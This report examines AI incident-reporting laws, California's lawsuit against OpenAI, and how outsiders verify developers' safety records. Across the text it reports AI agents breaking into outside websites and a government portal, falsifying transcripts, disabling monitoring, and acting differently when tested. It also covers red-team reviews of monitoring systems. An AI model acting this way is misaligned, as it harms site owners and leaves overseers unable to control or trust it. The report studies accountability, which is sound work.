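California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect on January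 1, 2026, and the attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
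- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have given them 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline but closely follows California's definitions.

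The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses incident reporting, but the table doesn't cover it.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code of practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
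| In force | January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reportable incident | The four kinds above | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Close to California's |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
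| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | No routine publication of incident reports | A yearly report by the office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

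### What the public learns from a confidential report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Readers may learn from the yearly summary roughly how many incidents developers reported, but not whose models were involved. If a developer publishes nothing about incidents all year, a reader can't tell whether it had none or reported several to the state.

Confidentiality has advantages. A developer can describe an unfixed weakness without helping attackers, and it may write more frankly if customers and rivals won't read the report. Officials can also compare reports from several companies and notice a shared problem, such as the one Irregular found in four developers' tests.

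But readers can benefit from these reports only indirectly, by trusting officials to act on them. A state could help readers a great deal by publishing how many reports each developer files, even without describing the incidents. Readers would then at least know when a company's public record was incomplete.

### Would the Medicare case have been reportable?

An OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 is a test case for these laws. OpenAI identified the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

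SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and reading non-public files on a statistics portal is far from a catastrophe. The incident would qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen between August 16 and September 15, depending on when OpenAI discovered the incident.

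The best argument that OpenAI had to report the incident comes from the EU code, because unauthorized access to a government system could be a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting period would then have ended by September 5 at the latest. OpenAI could reply that the breach wasn't serious, or that the duty didn't cover the model if the company had never put it on the European market. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition of an incident would probably have excluded the case anyway.

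Even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, whose portal its agent had entered.

The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53. It injured nobody, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but the outside investigators saw no sign that the agents meant to deceive people. The law's definition of an incident fits the disasters that lawmakers had in mind in 2025 much better than the incidents that happened in 2026.

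### When a developer's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 also requires developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating this part of it.

The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage, in models with high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

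OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card published with the model.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing long tasks alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

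OpenAI may be right about what its staff meant when they wrote the framework, but readers had only the text. They can't rely much on a published promise if the developer can decide what it means once keeping it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain why, so OpenAI could have narrowed the rule that way.

The case also shows a weakness in the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, observed that SB 53 requires a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Critics therefore have something to enforce only if the developer writes precise commitments. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

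### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16.

Bonta claimed that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. Both claims are under laws broader than SB 53, which the state can use to pursue incidents that injured nobody and that SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report.

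The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

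International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. One case might be a break-in and another a file uploaded to the wrong site. Readers can't compare the figure with Anthropic's four break-ins or AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions without a definition of losing control and the number of test runs.

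OpenAI had already published much of the other evidence:

| California's allegation | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|
| It lost control of agents over 80 times | Six reports in September and separate accounts of some other incidents |
| It ignored or missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack | A technical report describing signs in May, June and July |
| Agents gained administrator access to its own critical systems | An account of the July intrusion into its research cluster |
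| It misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring | Admissions that it should have responded earlier, but not that it had misled anyone |

According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI had described the six reports as an initial set that didn't reflect the full range or severity of incidents. CNA also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others had reported them. A careful reader in September would therefore have known that more incidents existed, but could not have estimated how many.

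California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, even the attorney general has the number of incidents but not the details of most of them.

California also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. This allegation bears directly on SB 53. If the state can prove it, the state's case may be stronger than the Midas Project's was, because it is easier to establish whether a monitoring system was running than what an ambiguous sentence meant.

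OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) has the longest version of his reply. In it, he pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new reporting framework, and said the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He didn't dispute the figure of 80 there or explain what it counts.

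Pusateri has a point that other developers had similar incidents. Four advocacy groups took that view in a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes companies investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of attacks and similar events. The examples range from the Medicare intrusion to a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote-count data, so the total depends heavily on what the groups include. But other companies' incidents don't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

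OpenAI and the state also interpret the Hugging Face attack differently. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. Bonta called it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's account of the missed signs supports Bonta's view, though signs that seemed obvious by August may have been hard to recognize in June.

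The fines may not matter much to OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

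California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make developers more reluctant to disclose, because it relies partly on the company's published reports. A company that had published less might have been harder to sue. But the state also treats OpenAI's withholding of information as part of the wrongdoing. Developers will probably respond to whichever point matters more to the court.

Other states are using general laws too. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes a subpoena that grew out of a letter from 15 attorneys general in August. The subpoena demands the names of employees who raised safety concerns, which could help investigators find witnesses. But it could also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing, leaving future investigators with fewer written records. SB 53 tries to encourage employees to raise concerns by extending whistleblower protections.

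### What investors are told

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have an older duty to publicly disclose important facts to investors. When something important happens between regular reports, they file a form called an 8-K. Between November 2022 and September 2025, 1,741 companies filed 8-Ks that concerned AI. The filings dealt almost entirely with business matters, such as licensing agreements, commitments to buy computing power and financial results, and rarely with safety. This finding comes from sorting the filings by subject rather than fully analyzing their text, so some may mention incidents in passing.

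Much of this silence about safety may be lawful. Companies generally have to disclose only material facts, those that a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. If an incident creates a 10% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $50 million, or about 0.01% of sales at a company that sells $400 billion a year. The same incident could be material at a small company but not at a giant one, even if it harmed the same number of people.

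Readers can't tell from the filings whether companies left out every unreported incident because it wasn't material. Someone would have to assess the materiality of each incident, and the companies make that judgment themselves.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, to define which AI incidents are material. They suggest examples such as systematic model failures and major service outages, and cite the commission's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents as a precedent. A clear definition would give companies less room to decide that an incident was unimportant. It would still serve investors first, so a developer might never report an intrusion that caused it no financial loss, even if the intrusion seriously harmed the victim. Developers whose shares aren't publicly traded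 generally don't have to file these reports.

### Models used only inside the company

Public reporting rules mostly take effect when a developer releases a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they make a new model available to others. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the company would never have had to publish one for it.

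Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, but developers' published frameworks must explain how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This resembles the fourth kind of incident in SB 53. OpenAI's duty to report it under the law depends on whether the agents used deception and how much catastrophic risk their behavior demonstrated.

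OpenAI has said it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It also wants to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators on more objective criteria for public disclosure. Such criteria would be better than having OpenAI's staff decide case by case. But the reports to the government would again not necessarily reach anyone besides officials.

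Lawmakers could close more of the gap by starting the duty to publish when a developer begins using a powerful model internally. The developer could then report what systems the model can reach, how much of its activity is monitored by staff or software, and how many incidents occurred over how many runs. Developers would object that this tells rivals how far their research has advanced. Delaying publication by a few months would remove much of that objection. SB 53 also already lets developers black out trade secrets in published documents if they describe what they removed and why.

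## Checking a record from outside the company

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so the public can't compare them with what the developers publish. Medical researchers have been able to make this kind of comparison for drug trials, because manufacturers must send their results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and outsiders can obtain the agency's reviews.

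### Comparing published results with compulsory files

A manufacturer must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in support of a new drug. It states in advance how it will measure success and later submits the results, including raw data that the agency's statisticians reanalyze. The FDA will therefore notice if the manufacturer drops a failed trial or switches to a more flattering measure, whereas medical journals receive only the articles that researchers send them.

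In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and others (2008) compared the two records for 12 antidepressants. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews of the other four were on the agency's website. Together, the reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

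The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, and matched articles to trials by drug, dose, number of patients, duration and lead investigator. If they found nothing, they contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps turned up an article.

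The researchers also compared each article's main result with the FDA's verdict. Few articles identified a main result, so they used the first comparison between drug and placebo in the article. In the table, "questionable" means the FDA judged the trial neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug missed its main goal but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
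|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%). The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%). In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance. Nine omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

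The drugs did work better than placebo on average, but the benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than in the full FDA data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the manufacturers had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them.

This gap would have been hard to find from the articles alone. Statisticians often look for missing trials by plotting each trial's result against its size, because the plot tends to be lopsided if small trials with poor results are absent. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes such plots for the published trials of the 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided, although nearly a third of all the trials were missing.

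Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison using 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Leading medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered publicly in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six of the other negative trials were never published, and the manufacturer combined the remaining two in one article that emphasized a positive result.

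The follow-up also lists the public registry number of each trial that had one. All 22 trials with a number appeared in a journal in some form, but six of the eight without one did not. The unregistered trials may mostly have been older, so this doesn't prove that registration caused the difference. The researchers think the new rules played a major role, but that publicity and lawsuits might have brought about much of the improvement anyway.

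A similar check on AI developers would need them to list their tests before running them, in a file that outsiders could read. SB 53 provides neither the list nor outside access to it. The attorney general's lawsuit allows only a crude comparison between more than 80 cases that OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state and the much smaller number it had published.

Even the FDA's files may lack trials that a manufacturer never planned to rely on. Both antidepressant comparisons also covered only whether the drugs worked, not the harm they caused, which is the closer parallel to an AI incident. Earlier work by the same group, mentioned in the follow-up, found that articles on the older drugs often reported serious side effects incompletely.

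### Using someone else's records

Compulsory reports are useful only if they are accurate. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors hadn't detected her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

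Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees described the crash on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company gave NHTSA the full video the same day. Its second report, ten days after the crash, didn't correct the omission.

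California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the taxis' permit, also met with Cruise on October 3. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video Cruise showed at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging only from another government agency. The department suspended the permit on October 24. Cruise disputed the department's account, saying it had shown the department the complete video, according to The Robot Report.

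The missing fact may have come from Cruise's own camera, since NHTSA had a copy of the video. It helped the DMV that Cruise had to deal with several agencies and that their officials talked to each other. A company that gives two readers different accounts risks being found out if they compare them. AI developers take a similar risk if they brief several governments, but most of the public can't see those briefings and so can't compare them with a system card.

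The penalties came later and were small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In November 2024, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that lets prosecutors revive the case if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

The authorities could tell that the report was incomplete by comparing it with the video, but finding out why was harder. According to Cruise, a law firm it hired interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to deceive regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

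Waymo, another robotaxi company, publishes data on its crashes and the miles its cars have driven. NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies must file with it, so outsiders can compare those reports with Waymo's list to look for missing crashes. Insurance claims provide another check, because the other people in a crash decide whether to file a claim. Insurers don't normally publish individual claims, though, so outsiders depend on studies that the insurer and the company agree to release.

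Even with a complete list of crashes, readers need to compare the cars with people driving on the same kinds of roads to tell which are safer. Suppose people crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million miles on freeways, and drive equally far on each. Their average is 2.5. A robotaxi that drives only in cities and crashes three times per million miles is 25% safer than people on the same streets, but looks 20% more dangerous than the human average. Comparing with that average could also make a company's cars look safer than they are if they drove mostly on freeways.

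The two sides also have to count the same kinds of crash. Drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to the police, while robotaxi companies may have to report equally minor contact. Comparing only crashes serious enough for both sides to record, such as those that set off an airbag, avoids most of this problem. A fair comparison of AI agents would similarly match their tasks, internet access and safeguards, since an agent that summarizes documents, for example, has few chances to break into computer systems.

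The closest equivalent to a crash victim's records in an AI incident is usually the log of a website that an agent visited. Hugging Face's logs revealed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. After other organizations reported similar intrusions, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own records. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), published on October 5, says OpenAI agents made edits without the approval that bots need, mostly in areas meant for testing. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, probably so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool.

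The foundation says the agents sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its public database of facts. It says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) links the statement to an incident report from that month. According to the report, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

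Wikimedia's engineers described the outage at the time in a ticket in their public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). They blamed scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk. They wrote this months before the foundation published its findings about OpenAI, so the later controversy can't have influenced their description. But they didn't name an operator, so the ticket doesn't help readers decide whether the scrapers were OpenAI's.

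The ticket also shows how people who keep logs can miss traffic when they rely on a sample. The engineers first limited traffic based on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, but the outage continued over the weekend. On Monday, they found a scraper in the query service's full logs that wasn't in the sample, and timeouts returned to normal once they restricted it. Small intrusions are even easier to miss, since an agent that makes 100 requests has a 46% chance of not appearing in such a sample.

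Identifying the operator is harder than noticing the traffic. The foundation says attribution is difficult and generally writes that it "believes" the agents were OpenAI's. According to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and hadn't verified that its agents caused the outage. Xataka's *La web abierta se diseñó para humanos* reports that it's unclear whether OpenAI had warned the foundation beforehand.

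The Wikimedia Foundation has reason to emphasize the harm, since it wants AI companies to help repair the damage their agents do. But it also reports finding no compromised systems or data and no sign that agents used its sites to coordinate. These findings weaken its complaint, so they are easier to believe than the link it draws between agents and the outage. OpenAI could settle the outage question by comparing its agents' logs with the times and queries in Wikimedia's.

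Most victims can't investigate as thoroughly as Wikimedia. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, and a small business may not keep logs long enough to check an incident from months ago. A victim's logs also cover only its own systems, so it can't use them to find out what instructions the agent had, how many other sites it tried, or how often similar agents did nothing wrong.

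### Repeating the test

Outsiders who doubt a developer's test result can try to repeat the test. They need the model, the questions, the scoring rules and enough detail about the developer's methods to know whether they are running the same test. They can then catch weak elicitation (a failure to draw out what the model can do), badly designed questions and scores that were due to luck.

Repeating a developer's test is most informative when the model shows more ability than the developer reported. METR's higher score for Claude on RE-Bench showed that the model could do better than Anthropic's figure suggested. If METR's score had been lower, readers would have learned little, because METR might have been worse at eliciting the model's abilities.

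Rare behavior is much harder to check. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, an outsider who makes 300 runs has a 74% chance of seeing nothing, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs, so an outsider would need roughly 70,000 runs under the same conditions for the same chance of seeing one. Few outside groups could pay for that many long tasks.

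Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are among the outsiders best placed to run demanding tests. OpenAI's system cards mention both as external evaluators. The institutes don't sell competing models, and they can sometimes test models without the usual safeguards, as AISI did in its hacking exercise. But they usually depend on developers for that access, and the developer may change the model after the tests.

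Rival developers also have the skills to check a company's record. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, according to a summary of an Engadget article by the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. Anthropic looked for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and attempts to get around safety checks. It found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns. Most of the models it tested, though not o3, flattered users to some degree.

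OpenAI found that Claude models were good at deciding which instructions should take priority and often declined to answer when they might be wrong. Declining prevents false answers but also withholds some correct ones, so a rival could present the same result as caution or as unhelpfulness.

A competitor has a motive to find faults, which makes its favorable findings more believable. But Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other was testing its models too, so both had some reason to be polite. They weren't especially friendly, though, since Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms. Anthropic also didn't test GPT-5, which was OpenAI's newest model and the one whose safety mattered most at the time.

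Outsiders can't reproduce the results behind many safety claims because the developer withholds what a tester would need. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. The paper calls this an "evidential inversion" because in most machine learning research, more important claims face stronger demands for evidence.

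Outsiders can check some results more easily than others. A paper on image recognition may come with its code, the trained model and a fixed set of test images, so anyone can run the test again. The questions in a general knowledge test are often available too. For a safety test, readers may get only the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused. When a company reports that outside experts found the model gave no meaningful help with weapons, it typically describes the result in prose without the procedure or the threshold. A company may also conclude that the model poses a low risk overall without giving a method that anyone could follow.

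Vishwarupe and colleagues base these ratings on published transparency scores and their own judgment, not on attempts to rerun the tests. The pattern is partly unavoidable, because publishing a set of weapons questions is more dangerous than publishing a set of animal photographs. But that danger doesn't explain why companies leave out thresholds or describe their methods vaguely.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose this case because it was the most cooperative disclosure they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and the British research center CETaS published their own evaluations. Anthropic also made one test easier to repeat by using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents instead of the live web, which changes from day to day. Even so, Anthropic had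 redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the claims most relevant to safety.

One proposal is that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to list every such claim in a paper and what a reader would need to check it. If publishing that material would be dangerous, qualified reviewers could examine it in private. If even private review is impossible, the authors could still describe what they did, but could not conclude from it that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

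The rule would match the strength of each claim to the evidence that others can examine. But NeurIPS controls only its own papers, and a company that found the rule inconvenient could put the claim in a system card instead. The conference could still influence what readers expect, as it did when it introduced a checklist for code and data that other conferences later adopted.

Repeated tests that produce the same result can also share an error. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each. If a model recognizes a test of its honesty, the developer, a government institute and a rival may all get the same reassuring but wrong result.

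### Insiders and leaks

Employees can reveal what a company knew and when, which outsiders can't learn from the model or a victim's logs. The German wiki's edit history shows what OpenAI's agents posted, but not who at the company knew about the posts. Reuters learned from employees that some of them had known for weeks.

When a whistleblower reports to an official body, officials may be able to demand documents that confirm or refute the claim. A journalist with an anonymous source usually has to find a second source or persuade someone to hand over a copy of the documents. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but readers may never hear about a report that stays with the authorities.

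Employees who speak out about their company aren't typical of its staff. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 100 are very worried about safety. If one in ten worried employees talks to reporters, and one in a thousand of the others does, reporters will hear from ten worried employees and about two others. More than 80% of their sources will be worried, though only 5% of the staff are. Readers therefore can't infer much about what most employees think from the number of critics who come forward.

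Differences in who speaks out can also favor the company. Employees may stay quiet because they fear losing their jobs, own shares in the company or believe in its work. Those who know most about an incident may also be the ones who handled it badly. Cruise's law firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, yet the DMV says it learned of it from another agency.

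Leaked facts are more useful than leaked opinions because others may be able to check them. If an employee says that staff discussed an alert on a certain date, an investigator can ask for the messages. A claim that safety has a low priority is harder to test, even when it comes from someone as well informed as Robinson. Leaked documents can also mislead, since the person who leaks an alarming email may leave out the reply that resolved the concern.

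### Omissions that outsiders can't find

All of these methods can miss an incident that stays within a company's own network. For example, OpenAI's internal agents were able to disable its monitoring, but no outside victim had logs of them, and outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they have never had access to. If OpenAI hadn't reported the case, the public could have found out only from an employee, or from officials if a law required the company to tell them and they chose to publish it.

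Tests that a developer abandons are just as hard to find. A developer might see alarming scores after the first 50 questions, stop the test, change the model and publish only the results of the next full test. This may be sensible engineering, but readers won't know how close the earlier version came to a threshold. Turner and colleagues could identify missing trials because manufacturers had registered them with the FDA. AI developers don't have to register their tests publicly before they begin, so outsiders can't tell when one is missing.

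Outsiders also can't learn from a company what the company itself hasn't found. Evidence of Claude's first break-in sat in Anthropic's logs from January until August, and during those months no employee could have leaked it and even an honest report would have omitted it. An investigator working inside the company could have read those logs. But when OpenAI's staff rebuilt a software service on July 5, they erased the messages that agents had left there, so even an investigator inside the company could no longer read them.

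## The terms on which outside investigators are let in

An investigator working inside a developer can read logs, code and internal documents that other outsiders can't get, but the developer chooses which ones. The developer usually also has a say in what the investigator may publish, so readers need to know the terms of the agreement to judge what the investigator could have found and reported.

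OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such testers typically used to send requests to the model over the internet, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains. They could see how the model behaved in their own tests, but not how the company used or monitored it internally.

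An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer, with access to internal systems on agreed terms. METR made the first such assessment of a leading developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR called one of the flaws it found "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues say that people on site are more likely to notice omissions because they can compare what a company tells them with what they see.

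### Six agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI has made at least six arrangements of this kind since July 2026. The table draws on several accounts of them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the access they had for a review by METR and Redwood Research. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the limits on what they could publish. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research lab Transluce, covers the lab's own terms. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcements of the other November agreements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash marks a term that none of these accounts gives.

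| Assessment | Who set the scope | Time on site | Data and staff access | Payment | Who may redact | Can assessors disclose redactions? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, published August 26 | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions | 6 days | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers; no direct access to infrastructure data | None, but free computing | OpenAI, for any non-public information except the basic terms | Yes | Full report of 91 pages |
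| Monitoring review, published October 22 | – | 3 weeks | Code, monitor settings, internal documents and about a dozen staff | METR's policy is to take none | OpenAI, for sensitive information | No | Broad summary of a 61-page internal report |
| Apollo Research | Agreed scope: four claims about subversion | 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | – | OpenAI may request removals, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions | Two reports |
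| METR, November | One agreed training run; METR sets priorities within it | – | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR's policy is to take none | – | – | – |
| Transluce | Agreed scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts; approved staff | None, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI may request removals of non-public information | Yes, if they affected the conclusions | Report on released models only |
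| Goodfire | – | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | – | – | Findings as the work progresses |

The monitoring review shows that deep access doesn't guarantee an informative public report. Rein and Kaufman could read OpenAI's code, unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and had more than three times as long. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but the public got only a short summary. The August report on the break-in ran to 91 pages and included the investigators' doubts about their own methods. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

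A company may well give outside investigators more access if they agree to publish less of what they find. This can be good for safety, because the company can fix the weaknesses whether or not they are published, but it makes it harder for readers to judge the company for themselves.

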